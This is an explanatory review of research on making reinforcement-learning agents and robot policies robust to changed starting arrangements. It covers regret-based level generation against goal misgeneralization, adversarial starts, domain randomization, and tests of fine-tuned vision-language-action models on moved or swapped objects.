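Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three games where a mouse moves around a 13-by-13 grid. Each cell has a 25% chance of being a wall, and the mouse's network receives the whole grid as input. The mouse earns 1 point for reaching the cheese or, in the third game, for each chest it opens with a key.

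| Game | Usual training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish usually apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10% |

The wrong goals are going to the corner, going to the dish, and collecting more keys than the mouse needs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They tested the agents on distinguishing levels. The last column gives the approximate minimum share at which domain randomization produced the right behaviour. Below that share, agents trained this way pursued the wrong goal in the test even though they still did well in ordinary levels.

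The two thresholds of about 10% are higher than one might expect from Langosco and colleagues' work, where a random coin position in 2% of the training levels was enough. The thresholds depend on details of the game. In the dish game, the network's input recorded the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, which made the dish easier to learn. When the input recorded each position once, domain randomization was fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels.

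The regret-based methods were robust level replay and ACCEL, each with two ways of estimating regret. The first, practical estimate is

$$\hat G(\pi;\theta)=\hat V_{\max}(\theta)-\hat V_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta)$$

where θ is the level, V̂_max is the highest return the agent has ever achieved there, and V̂_latest is its current average return. The second, the "oracle" estimate, replaces V̂_max with the best possible return, which a separate program calculates. For the cheese games, the program finds the shortest path. For keys and chests, it compares 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect them. Few realistic tasks would allow such a calculation, so the oracle mainly shows what better regret estimates could achieve.

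In the corner game, all the regret-based methods learned to go to the cheese when only 1% of the training levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three games at every nonzero share tested. At the smallest share, 0.001%, the generator would have produced only about 16 distinguishing levels during training on a cheese game, if each of the 256 parallel copies of the game received one new level at a time. ACCEL found some of these levels and filled its list with edited copies.

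Regret-based training took about twice as long as domain randomization, 80 minutes instead of 40 in the cheese games, because the agent also had to play levels it didn't learn from. In the dish game, extra training with domain randomization gradually corrected the agent's behaviour at a share of 0.1%. At lower shares, the agent was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than agents trained with most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million.

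### A map of cheese positions

The most direct evidence about moved objects comes from a test in the corner game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and the mouse's starting position fixed and put the cheese in each of 122 free cells in turn. They coloured each cell by the return the agent earned when the cheese was there.

Agents trained with the more advanced methods, or with more distinguishing levels, could find the cheese in a larger part of the grid. But some maps had blind spots, cells where the agent failed to get the cheese. An average score could easily hide these. The maps show only one of the eight agents trained in each condition, so the exact locations of the blind spots may not mean much.

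This test changes only the position of one object. It falls just outside Wang and Liu's definition of an environmental state perturbation, because the mouse can't move the cheese. For a policy, though, the problem is much the same as when someone has moved a bowl across a table.

The regret-based methods worked only when the generator or the edits could move the cheese. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could change the walls and the mouse's starting position but not the cheese's position, so ACCEL could copy a distinguishing level but not turn an ordinary level into one. When training contained no distinguishing levels, these methods failed too. In a separate experiment, the edits could put the cheese anywhere, and ACCEL succeeded even when the generator produced no distinguishing levels. The designer therefore has to make moved cheese possible, but doesn't have to know how often it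 will occur or which positions will cause trouble.

### Why estimated regret failed with keys and chests

In the keys-and-chests game, ACCEL with the practical estimate of regret did worse than domain randomization. The estimate compares the agent's current return with its past best. Suppose the best possible return in a level is 0.98 and the agent has earned 0 every time it has played. The true regret is 0.98, but the estimate is 0 because the agent's current and best returns are both 0. The algorithm therefore drops the level as if the agent had nothing to learn from it.

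This is a smaller problem in the cheese games, where a wandering mouse sometimes finds the cheese by accident, which raises the estimate. With only three chests in a distinguishing level, the agent rarely gets a high return by chance, so the algorithm chose these levels less often when it used the practical estimate. The effect was worse for ACCEL than for robust level replay, probably because ACCEL made edited copies of levels that the estimate had wrongly rated highly.

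Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest estimating the best return with either a separate policy, as PAIRED does, or a value network. A separate policy would help only if it learned to solve levels that the main agent can't, and PAIRED's simple racing tracks show that such a policy can also mislead the adversary. Rutherford and colleagues proposed in 2024 to choose levels by how much the agent can learn from them, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't test whether this prevents goal misgeneralization.

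### The same methods with minimax value

In an appendix, Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced regret with the negative of the agent's return, which turned robust level replay and two versions of ACCEL into minimax value methods. The resulting agents did badly on both distinguishing and ordinary levels.

The adversary quickly filled its list with levels where the agent earned nothing. With most training mixtures, about 80% of these levels in the corner game were unsolvable because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with only about 18% of levels from the ordinary generator. The unsolvable share fell to around half when distinguishing levels were more common, since walls are less likely to cut off cheese in the middle of the grid than in a corner.

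Training stalls when an agent never earns a reward, and Wang and Liu designed Boosted Adversarial Training to avoid this. Removing unsolvable levels from the list would only partly fix minimax value, because the adversary would still favour levels where even the best policy earns little, such as mazes where the cheese is very far away.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a general version of this result. If the best possible return in the adversary's chosen levels is v, there is a minimax value policy that earns the lowest available return of at least v in other levels. When v is 0, a minimax value policy may therefore earn nothing in the test.

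### When the agent can't see the arrangement

Minimax regret has a similar weakness when part of the level is hidden. The robot that can open only one of two closed cupboards can guarantee a regret of at most 0.5 by opening each cupboard half the time. If a third level has the bowl in plain view on the table, a policy that opens each cupboard half the time and picks up the visible bowl only half the time has a regret of 0.5 on all three levels. No policy can have a lower maximum regret, so this one counts as optimal.

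The adversary's objective does not correct this. It can keep choosing the cupboards forever, for a regret of 0.5, and the agent will get little practice with the visible bowl. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the part of the regret that no policy can remove *irreducible*. Their guarantee for hidden levels weakens from ε to ε + g, where g is found by taking the smallest achievable maximum regret and subtracting the irreducible regret in the test. For the visible bowl, g is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.

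They suggest a refinement like the one Beukman and colleagues proposed in 2024, which minimises the largest regret first and then uses regret in the remaining levels to choose among the policies that tie. This would favour a robot that always picks up the visible bowl. The problem could affect PAIRED and ACCEL in the maze experiments, where the agent could see only part of the maze, but not in the mouse games, where the agent could see everything.

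### Steering a robot into difficult starts

A level generator can put a wall or a piece of cheese anywhere, but nobody can do that with a physical robot. *Deep Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Object Disentangling* (Laux, Arenz and colleagues, 2020) used an adversary that moves the robot into difficult starting states. The robot arm held an S-shaped object tangled with an O-shaped one and had to pull the two apart without a collision.

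Each training episode began in one of four known positions. The adversary controlled the arm for the first H steps, and the agent controlled it for the rest of the episode. The adversary's reward at each step was −V(s′), the negative of the return that the agent's value network predicted from the new state. The adversary and the agent took turns learning. Because the adversary used the robot's own actions, every start it created was reachable.

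Laux and colleagues then tested the agents from four new positions that varied slightly from the training positions. The table compares ordinary SAC with the version in which the adversary took only one step. That version had done best in simulation.

| Success rate (%) | Ordinary SAC | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, training positions | 90.5 ± 4.8 | 88.1 ± 5.0 |
| Simulation, new positions | 17.0 ± 6.6 | 39.7 ± 5.3 |
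| Real robot, training positions | 80.0 ± 9.4 | 90.0 ± 10.0 |
| Real robot, new positions | 10.0 ± 6.1 | 41.7 ± 17.3 |

The improvement in simulation is probably real, since all nine versions with an adversary succeeded more often on average from the new positions than ordinary SAC did. The size of the improvement is less certain because Laux and colleagues chose the best version by its results on those same positions. The real robot's results have wide margins of error, and even the improved agents failed in most trials from new positions.

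The adversary is rewarded when the agent's returns are low, so this is a minimax value method. It avoids unsolvable starts only because Laux and colleagues assume the robot can get from any state to any other. That assumption wouldn't hold for an arm that can knock a bowl off a table. The adversary also relies on the agent's value network, which may predict high returns in unfamiliar states where the agent would fail, as happened in Amidar. The adversary would then overlook some of the worst starts.

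A second experiment tested whether the adversary needs to be trained. The agent, a point in a maze, had to reach a goal from any starting position, but every training episode began near the goal. Ordinary SAC succeeded from 27% of starting positions, SAC with a randomly moving adversary from 28%, and the versions with trained adversaries from 51% to 59%. The random adversary seldom got far from the goal, so it gave the agent little new practice. Laux and colleagues note that in a simulated maze, training episodes could start everywhere. Their method is more useful when a robot can't be reset to arbitrary positions.

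Both experiments mainly changed the agent's own state. The S-shaped object moved with the arm that held it, and no object moved independently. An adversary could use the same method to push a loose bowl around before handing over control, but these results don't show how well that would work.

### Reordering boxes on a conveyor

In *Adjustable Robust Reinforcement Learning for Online 3D Bin Packing*, Pan, Chen and Lin (2023) let an adversary change the order of objects. Boxes of different sizes arrive on a conveyor, and the agent has to pack the one at the front into a container before it can pack the next. The return is the percentage of the container's volume filled when no more boxes fit. At each step, the adversary can move one of the next few boxes to the front of the queue.

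They tested an adapted version of RARL, in which the opponent rearranged boxes instead of pushing a robot. They also wanted to avoid sacrificing too much performance in normal conditions, so they proposed a weighted objective:

$$\max_\pi\;\eta(\pi,P^o)+\alpha\,\eta(\pi,P^w)$$

The first term is the return with boxes in their normal order, and the second is the return with the adversary's order. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. AR2L uses a third network that also reorders the boxes. This network receives the same reward as the packing agent but is penalized for departing from either the normal order or the adversary's. The packing agent then trains on the resulting compromise between the two orders.

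Pan and colleagues justify the compromise with a lower bound on the weighted objective. The bound contains a penalty divided by (1 − γ)². They set γ to 1 for the packing task, which makes the penalty infinite unless the different orders coincide. The bound therefore guarantees nothing in this task, and only the experiments support the method.

The table shows the average percentage of the container filled when the adversary could choose among the next 20 boxes. The columns give the share of box sequences that the adversary reordered.

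| Training | None | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.0 | 59.7 | 41.9 |
| RARL with reordering | 72.0 | 64.6 | 58.7 |
| AR2L, α = 0.3 | 76.7 | 65.6 | 52.7 |
| AR2L, α = 1 | 76.1 | 66.7 | 58.5 |

RARL raised the result under reordering by 17 points but lowered it by 5 points in normal conditions. AR2L with α = 1 gave nearly the same protection and lowered the normal result by less than 1 point. With a weaker adversary that could choose among only five boxes, AR2L with α = 1 did slightly better than ordinary training in the normal order, 77.4% against 76.2%.

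These results suggest that RARL can protect against a changed arrangement if its opponent controls the arrangement. However, each method faced an adversary trained against it, so the agents didn't all pack the same sequences, and a better adversary might have found harder ones. Pan and colleagues also didn't calculate the best possible packing for each reordered sequence. Some of the loss may have been unavoidable, since the adversary tended to bring small boxes forward, which makes packing harder for any policy.

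The adversary could also look at the container and intervene before every box. Someone who shuffles the boxes once before packing begins has much less control, so the drop from 77% to 42% probably overstates the harm from an unfamiliar starting order.

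## Does training on many arrangements work better?

An adversary that picks arrangements needs a good estimate of regret, or it may fill training with starts from which no agent can succeed. A simpler option is to draw a new arrangement at random for each training episode and maximise the average return. This is domain randomization applied to the starting state instead of the physics. It has already appeared as a baseline in two sets of experiments. Agents that practised from varied starts coped much better with extra objects in the Overcooked kitchen, and random levels were enough in the cheese experiments once 1% to 10% of them distinguished the right goal from the wrong one.

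### Too many arrangements to memorise

Suppose a table has 20 positions and holds five different objects, with at most one object in each position. The first object can go in any of 20 places, the second in any of the remaining 19, and so on:

$$20\times19\times18\times17\times16=1{,}860{,}480$$

A million randomly arranged training episodes would cover about 42% of the possible arrangements, most of them only once. A physical robot trained for 10,000 episodes would encounter about 0.5%. The policy therefore can't rely on memorising a response to each arrangement, because it has to succeed in ones it has never encountered.

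Generalising is feasible because few tasks depend on all five positions. If the robot has to put the bowl on the plate and the other objects aren't in the way, only the positions of the bowl and the plate matter. These two objects can be arranged in 20 × 19 = 380 ways, and 1,000 random episodes would include about 93% of them. Neighbouring positions also require similar movements, so a network can often handle combinations it wasn't trained on.

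The policy still has to learn which positions matter. If the bottle always stands right behind the bowl during training, reaching for the spot in front of the bottle works just as well as reaching for the bowl. When the objects are placed randomly, only reaching for the bowl still earns the reward. But this works only for the features that the designer randomises. In CoinRun, the agent learned the wrong goal because the coin's position never changed, even though the levels varied in many other ways.

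A policy trained to maximise an average can also fail in rare cases, and the earlier bound on new starts doesn't rule this out. If a household always uses one arrangement, that arrangement is 1.86 million times as common there as it was in training. If training on random arrangements protects a robot in that household, it is because the network generalises well.

### Practising from more reachable starts

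Random placement requires a simulator that can put objects anywhere, or a person who keeps rearranging the table. An agent can also create new starts by wandering before it begins the task. These starts are all reachable, as Weltevrede and colleagues define the term, because the agent's actions led to them. Practice from them will obviously help if the test begins in one of the same states, but it is less obvious that it should help with unreachable starts, which no action in training could have produced.

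*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example to explain how training on many arrangements could work better. An agent starts at the end of one arm of a cross and has to move to the centre. Each of the four training environments has its own background colour and starting arm. An agent that always goes straight to the centre sees each colour on only one arm, where the correct move is always the same, so it can choose its move by colour and ignore its position. PPO agents learned all four environments perfectly but failed when the background was a new colour.

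The direct routes include only four of the 16 combinations of colour and position. For an agent that practises in all 16, colour no longer predicts the right move. Agents with this wider practice handled the new background, although nothing they did in training could have changed the background's colour. The extra states worked like data augmentation, in which programmers train an image classifier on altered copies of its pictures so that it learns to ignore irrelevant details.

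Explore-Go applies the same idea to larger environments:

1. At the start of each training episode, the algorithm draws a random number of steps between 0 and a limit K.
2. For that many steps, the agent ignores the task's reward and seeks out situations it has rarely encountered.
3. Wherever it ends up, an ordinary episode begins, and the agent attempts the task from there.
4. The agent learns the task only from the ordinary part of the episode.

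The exploration data can be misleading, so discarding it is less wasteful than it seems. Q-learning estimates the value of a state partly from the value of the action that the policy would take next. An exploring agent usually takes a different action, so it seldom observes the reward that the policy's action would have brought. The estimates for rarely visited states are then based on other poor estimates. If the agent instead tries to complete the task from the new state, it observes how well its policy performs there.

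Weltevrede and colleagues tested this in Four Rooms, a grid of four rooms joined by narrow doorways, where the agent must reach a goal. They trained agents on 200 layouts with different doorways, goals and starting positions, and tested them on 200 others. The agent can't move the doorways or the goal, and each test layout combined them in a way that did not occur in training, so the test layouts were unreachable during training. Over 20 repetitions, Explore-Go improved the test results of both DQN and PPO agents, although the PPO agents did worse on the training layouts. The comparison counted the exploration steps, so the Explore-Go agents learned from less data than the ordinary ones.

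More exploration did not by itself improve results on the test layouts. Another method, which keeps exploring throughout training, tried a larger share of the possible states and actions than Explore-Go, but it did worse on those layouts and its value estimates were less accurate. The same happened when Weltevrede and colleagues increased the exploration bonus of an ordinary DQN agent. They acknowledge that these results don't fully separate the effect of training on more states and actions from the effect of more accurate value estimates.

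Exploration in Four Rooms changes only the agent's own state, yet it made the agents better at handling moved goals and doorways. This is some evidence that practice with one kind of starting change can help with another. However, the 200 training layouts already contained many different goals and doorways. If the goal had always been in the same place, exploration would not have moved it, and the agent could still have learned to go to that spot. Most of the other tests also involved reaching a place or a position, so it is unclear how much Explore-Go would help a robot that has to handle several objects. An arm that pushed objects around while exploring would at least create new arrangements, as long as the objects stayed on the table.

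### Learning more than one route

Another way to prepare for unfamiliar starts is to make the agent solve the same task by several routes, so that it gains experience in more of the environment. SMERL did this with a separate label for each solution. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, reward a whole set of attempts together. With n attempts from the same state s, the objective is

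$$f(s,\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n)=\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R(\tau_i)\Bigr)\,d(s,\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n)$$

Here R(τᵢ) is the return of attempt i, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and d measures diversity. In the grid tasks, d is the fraction of attempts that visited different sets of rooms, or 0 if they all visited the same set. The experiments used n = 4. Four perfect attempts score 0 if they all visited the same set of rooms and ½ if they visited two different sets between them. Two perfect attempts and two failures also score ½ if all four visited different sets. All four attempts get the same credit, so the agent can learn to repeat a failed attempt that went somewhere new.

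Hamid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a policy that had learned from expert demonstrations, training it on 50 fixed pairs of layout and instruction. For the test, they kept the layout and instruction but started the agent in a different room. They chose the new starts from rooms that the original policy had visited in 100 attempts with extra randomness, so they were reachable. The table compares success rates from the usual and new starts. REINFORCE is a simpler algorithm related to PPO.

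| Task | Before fine-tuning | PPO | REINFORCE | Polychromic PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 70.4 → 65.0 | 89.2 → 15.3 | 89.6 → 82.7 | 92.4 → 88.7 |
| Goto | 34.2 → 30.2 | 46.2 → 21.1 | 73.0 → 41.3 | 80.2 → 60.6 |
| Pickup | 21.4 → 15.2 | 33.4 → 12.5 | 39.8 → 22.0 | 63.2 → 33.4 |
| Synthseq | 20.2 → 20.0 | 32.2 → 16.6 | 45.4 → 19.3 | 47.0 → 30.6 |
| Bosslevel | 20.6 → 23.8 | 38.8 → 26.6 | 33.4 → 22.5 | 45.2 → 34.3 |

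Fine-tuning with ordinary PPO improved the policy's performance from the usual starts but worsened it from new ones in four of the five tasks. In Four Rooms, the policy succeeded in 65% of attempts from the new starts before fine-tuning and in only 15.3% afterwards. The original policy did nearly as well from the new starts as from the usual ones, so the difficulty of the new starts can't explain so large a drop. Fine-tuning must have destroyed some of the ability the policy had gained from the demonstrations.

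Polychromic PPO had the highest success rate from the new starts in all five tasks, though it still lost almost half of its success rate in Pickup. Some of its advantage may come from training on a wider set of starts rather than from the diversity objective. To compare attempts from the same state, the algorithm picks states that the agent reached during an episode and begins eight more attempts from each, which standard PPO doesn't do. Training PPO with the same extra starts but its usual objective would show how much each part contributes. The good result for REINFORCE in Four Rooms shows that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always lead to a collapse.

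All of these tests moved the agent but not the objects. An agent that learns several routes to a red ball also learns more of the building's layout, but it may never have trained with the ball in another room.

### An adversary limited to plausible environments

Random generation has another drawback when environments are complicated, because most random collections of shapes don't look like anything in a kitchen. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) cites an earlier finding that robots trained on randomly generated objects were worse at grasping realistic objects than robots trained on the same number of realistic ones. The paper's own method, DRAGEN, uses an adversary to generate environments but keeps them close to a given set of examples.

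The method tries to minimise the expected cost under the worst distribution in an uncertainty set 𝒫:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\bigl[C_E(\pi_\theta)\bigr]$$

C is the cost to the policy π_θ in environment E and acts as a negative return. This approach, called *distributionally robust optimisation*, lies between training on random environments and training only for the worst case. The adversary can shift the mixture of environments towards difficult ones, but only within a fixed distance of the training examples. The uncertainty set here contains different environments, whereas the one in a robust MDP contains different outcomes of each action.

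The result depends on how the method measures distance. A small change to every pixel of a picture may produce nothing but noise, whereas a mug with a slightly narrower opening is still a mug. DRAGEN therefore measures distance in a compressed description of the environment:

1. Train a policy on the example environments, such as a set of mugs to grasp, and record its cost in each.
2. Train an *autoencoder*. One network, the encoder, compresses each environment into a short list of numbers z, and another, the decoder, rebuilds the environment from z.
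3. At the same time, train a third network to predict the policy's cost from z.
4. Take some of the examples and change their z to raise the predicted cost.
5. Decode the altered lists into new environments, add these to the training set and train the policy further. Then repeat from step 1.

The change in step 4 follows the rule

$$z\leftarrow z_0+\eta\,\nabla_z\bigl[\tilde C_z(\pi_\theta)-\lambda\,\lVert z-z_0\rVert\bigr]$$

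Here z₀ describes the original example, C̃ is the predicted cost, η is the step size and λ is the penalty for moving away from the example. Moving further is worthwhile only while the predicted cost rises by more than λ per unit of distance. The decoder has learned to rebuild realistic mugs, so a z near z₀ usually gives another realistic mug.

Ren and Majumdar also limit how steeply the predicted cost can change with z, so environments that are close together must have similar predicted costs. Without this limit, the adversary could use its allowed distance to change features that don't affect the task, such as the colour of a mug.

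In simulation, the method produced policies that generalised well to new objects and backgrounds. In grasping tests with a real robot, its policies transferred from simulation better than policies trained with domain randomization. This is evidence that a restrained adversary can work better than random variation, but the adversary changed only object shapes and the appearance of backgrounds, not the positions of objects.

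The same procedure could work on arrangements if the autoencoder learned to represent them. The decoder's output would still need a check for impossible arrangements, since a point halfway between two realistic ones might decode to a bottle standing inside a bowl. The decoder would also tend to reproduce patterns in its training examples. If the bowl is always on the left in those examples, the adversary probably won't find an arrangement with the bowl on the right, even if the robot would do badly there.

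### Moved and swapped objects after fine-tuning

Many current robot policies start from a large vision-language-action model that has learned from demonstrations of many tasks, which might help them cope better with new arrangements. Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, tested this with π0.5, the model that RobustRLlib used for the battery task. They gave it one demonstration of each of ten long LIBERO tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove.

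The model first learned to imitate the demonstration. Kowshik and colleagues then froze it and used reinforcement learning to train a small second network that corrects its movements. The model proposes the next ten actions, and the second network replaces them with ten of its own. The robot loses a point for each block of ten actions until it completes the task, which rewards finishing early. Reinforcement learning raised the average success rate from 33.5% to 91.2%.

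They then applied the LIBERO-PRO swap test, in which two objects exchange starting positions, to five of the tasks. The imitation policies fell from an average of 38.9% to 0%, and the fine-tuned policies from 88.7% to 0%. Each fine-tuned result comes from 50 attempts by each of three separately trained policies, so all 750 attempts across the five tasks failed. If the true success rate were above 0.4%, the probability of 750 failures in a row would be below 5%.

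On the same five tasks, changing the colour, texture or size of the objects lowered the fine-tuned policies' success rate only from 88.7% to 82.0%. The policies could evidently still use the camera image when the objects looked different. They failed when the same objects swapped places, as we would expect if they had mostly learned where to reach. But success rates alone don't show whether the arm went to the old position, grasped the wrong object or stopped. Kowshik and colleagues attribute the failures to the need for new behaviour, because a swap changes the best order of grasps and the best direction of approach.

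Smaller movements reduced success rates less. In a separate test on three tasks, the relevant objects started at random positions within 5, 10 or 20 cm of their usual places and were turned by a small angle. The table gives the average success rates, including those of an imitation policy trained on 50 human demonstrations of each task.

| Objects moved by up to | One demonstration | One demonstration, then reinforcement learning | 50 demonstrations |
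|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 10.4% | 63.6% | 79.3% |
| 10 cm | 6.4% | 35.6% | 63.3% |
| 20 cm | 2.2% | 14.2% | 24.7% |

From the usual positions, the fine-tuned policies succeeded in 85.8% of attempts at these three tasks, so even a movement of up to 5 cm lowered their success rate by about 22 percentage points. The distances in the table are upper limits. A quarter of the area of a circle with a radius of 10 cm lies within 5 cm of its centre, so many of the "10 cm" tests involved much smaller movements. In the easiest task, where the robot puts a black bowl in a drawer, the success rate was 88.7% within 5 cm and 70.0% within 10 cm. If the positions were spread evenly and the extra turning made no difference, the robot succeeded about 64% of the time when the bowl had moved between 5 and 10 cm.

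The policy trained on 50 demonstrations did better on average, although the fine-tuned policy beat it at every distance in the black bowl task. The gap may have arisen because the small correcting network is less capable than the full model, so Kowshik and colleagues trained the full model on 50 successful attempts by the fine-tuned policy. The resulting policy handled moved objects even worse than the fine-tuned one. The human demonstrations covered a wider range of positions and movements, which suggests that the variety of the examples explains the gap, rather than their number or the network.

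### Widening the starts step by step

If a lack of variety is the problem, training from more positions should help. But a policy that rarely succeeds has little to learn from, and at 20 cm the fine-tuned policies nearly always failed two of the three tasks. Kowshik and colleagues therefore widened the range of starting positions gradually. The robot trained with objects up to 5 cm from their usual places until it succeeded in more than 60% of test attempts, then with objects up to 10 cm away, and finally up to 20 cm. It received no further demonstrations.

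They tried this on the two harder tasks. With the moka pots, the success rate for movements of up to 10 cm rose from 22.7% to 75.3%, almost equal to the 76.0% of the policy with 50 demonstrations. In the task of putting cans of soup and tomato sauce in a basket, it rose from 14.0% to 28.7%, still far below the 68.7% of the policy with 50 demonstrations. The robot probably never reached the 20 cm stage in the soup task, because its success rate at 10 cm stayed well under the threshold.

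The gradual training also gave the robot more practice, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. And after the robot has trained with objects up to 10 cm away, positions within that range are no longer unfamiliar. The result shows that reinforcement learning can work across a wider range of positions if training includes them, but not that it works outside that range.

Swapping two objects would be harder for this approach. A pot can move 10 cm in small steps, and the robot can use nearly the same movement after each one. Two objects could also change places gradually by moving around each other, but at some point the robot would have to grasp them in a different order or approach from another side. The gradual training covered only movements of up to 20 cm, so it doesn't show whether the robot could learn to make that change.

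### A changed pose for the robot arm

Reinforcement learning looks more effective in a study by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RLinf-Co*, which also used π0.5. They trained the model with demonstrations on a real robot and simulated demonstrations generated from them, then fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning in the simulator. So that the model wouldn't forget how to act in the real world, they kept a term for imitating the real demonstrations:

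$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{real}})$$

The first term is the reinforcement learning loss, and the second is the error in imitating the real demonstrations, weighted by β. Without the second term, the real robot's success rate at putting an object into a bowl fell from 81.3% to about 40%, even though performance in the simulator kept improving.

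The robustness test used the same task but started with the gripper 5 cm from its usual position and rotated by 30 degrees.

| Training | Usual pose | Changed pose | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations | 71.9% | 40.0% | 31.9 |
| Real and simulated demonstrations | 68.8% | 55.0% | 13.8 |
| Both, then reinforcement learning | 81.3% | 70.0% | 11.3 |

The drop was smallest with reinforcement learning, but only 2.5 points smaller than with real and simulated demonstrations. The test combined four objects with five changed poses, for 20 situations. With one attempt in each, a single extra success would change the score by 5 points, so a 2.5-point difference means very little. Most of the gain in robustness came from adding the simulated demonstrations. Reinforcement learning mainly raised the success rate from both the usual and the changed poses.

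The two columns also come from somewhat different tests. The object and the bowl started at various positions in the tests with the usual pose, while each object had one fixed position in the tests with a changed pose. Part of each drop could therefore reflect how hard those four positions were. This matters less when comparing the training methods, since all of them were tested from the same starts.

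### Why fine-tuning helped with one change and not the other

The policies that scored 70% and 0% faced different changes. Shi and colleagues, who reported the 70%, moved the arm but left the object and the bowl in place. An arm that starts 5 cm to one side can return to a familiar path after a short correction, and reinforcement learning gives a robot plenty of practice at small corrections. In the swap test, where the other policy scored 0%, the familiar path leads to the wrong place, so returning to it makes matters worse.

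The robots had also practised with different ranges of starts. In the pick-and-place task, both the demonstrations and the tests varied the object's position within an area of 20 by 25 cm and the bowl's within 10 by 20 cm, so the robot had to learn to look for the object. Kowshik and colleagues used a single demonstration and LIBERO's usual starts, so a policy could succeed with a much narrower rule. The gradual training suggests that their policies might have done better if they had practised with the pots in many places.

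Reporting each type of starting change separately, as LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO do, is more informative than a single average over "unseen states", which could combine 70% for a moved arm with 0% for swapped objects and hide the difference between them. *Agent Priors-Guided Policy Learning* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites LIBERO-Plus as evidence that vision-language-action models remain sensitive to changes in layout and object position despite training on very large datasets.

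None of these tests of fine-tuned policies includes a minimax method. Hamid and colleagues reward diversity, Kowshik and colleagues widen the range of starts as the robot's success rate improves, and Shi and colleagues use random placements. These tests show what ordinary fine-tuning and varied practice can do, but not whether an adversary would have chosen better starts. A direct test could train two copies of a policy for the same number of episodes, one with random positions within 20 cm and the other with positions chosen for high regret, and then test both after swapping the objects.

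### Making the number of arrangements matter less

The robot needs less variety in training if its policy treats many arrangements as the same problem. A grasp, for instance, usually depends on where the gripper is relative to the bowl, not on where the bowl stands on the table. If p is the object's position and R its orientation, a position x on the table becomes

$$x^{\text{rel}}=R^{\top}(x-p)$$

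in coordinates centred on the object. Suppose the gripper is 20 cm to the right of the bowl. If someone moves both of them 14 cm to the left, x changes but x^rel doesn't, so a policy that uses only x^rel will make exactly the same movement relative to the bowl. For such a policy, the 20 positions on the table are a single case as far as the grasp is concerned.

Jiang and colleagues built this kind of structure into policies that learn by imitation. A language model divides the demonstrations into skills, such as grasping or opening a drawer, and proposes several structures for each skill. The system trains one policy for each structure, and a second language model picks which policy to use during a task. In five long tasks with twelve demonstrations each, the system succeeded in 50% of attempts after the objects had moved. An ordinary policy that learned each whole task from the same demonstrations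 succeeded in 10%.

That comparison changes several things at once, because the system also splits up the tasks and chooses between policies as it goes. A second experiment, with six shorter tasks, shows more clearly how much the choice of structure matters. With two demonstrations of each task, policies with structures designed for each skill succeeded in 89.6% of attempts in unfamiliar situations, compared with 37.9% for policies that all used the same fixed structure based on relative positions. Relative coordinates therefore don't solve the problem for every skill. They suit a grasp in open space, but a policy that considers only the gripper and the bowl may drive the arm into a bottle standing between them.
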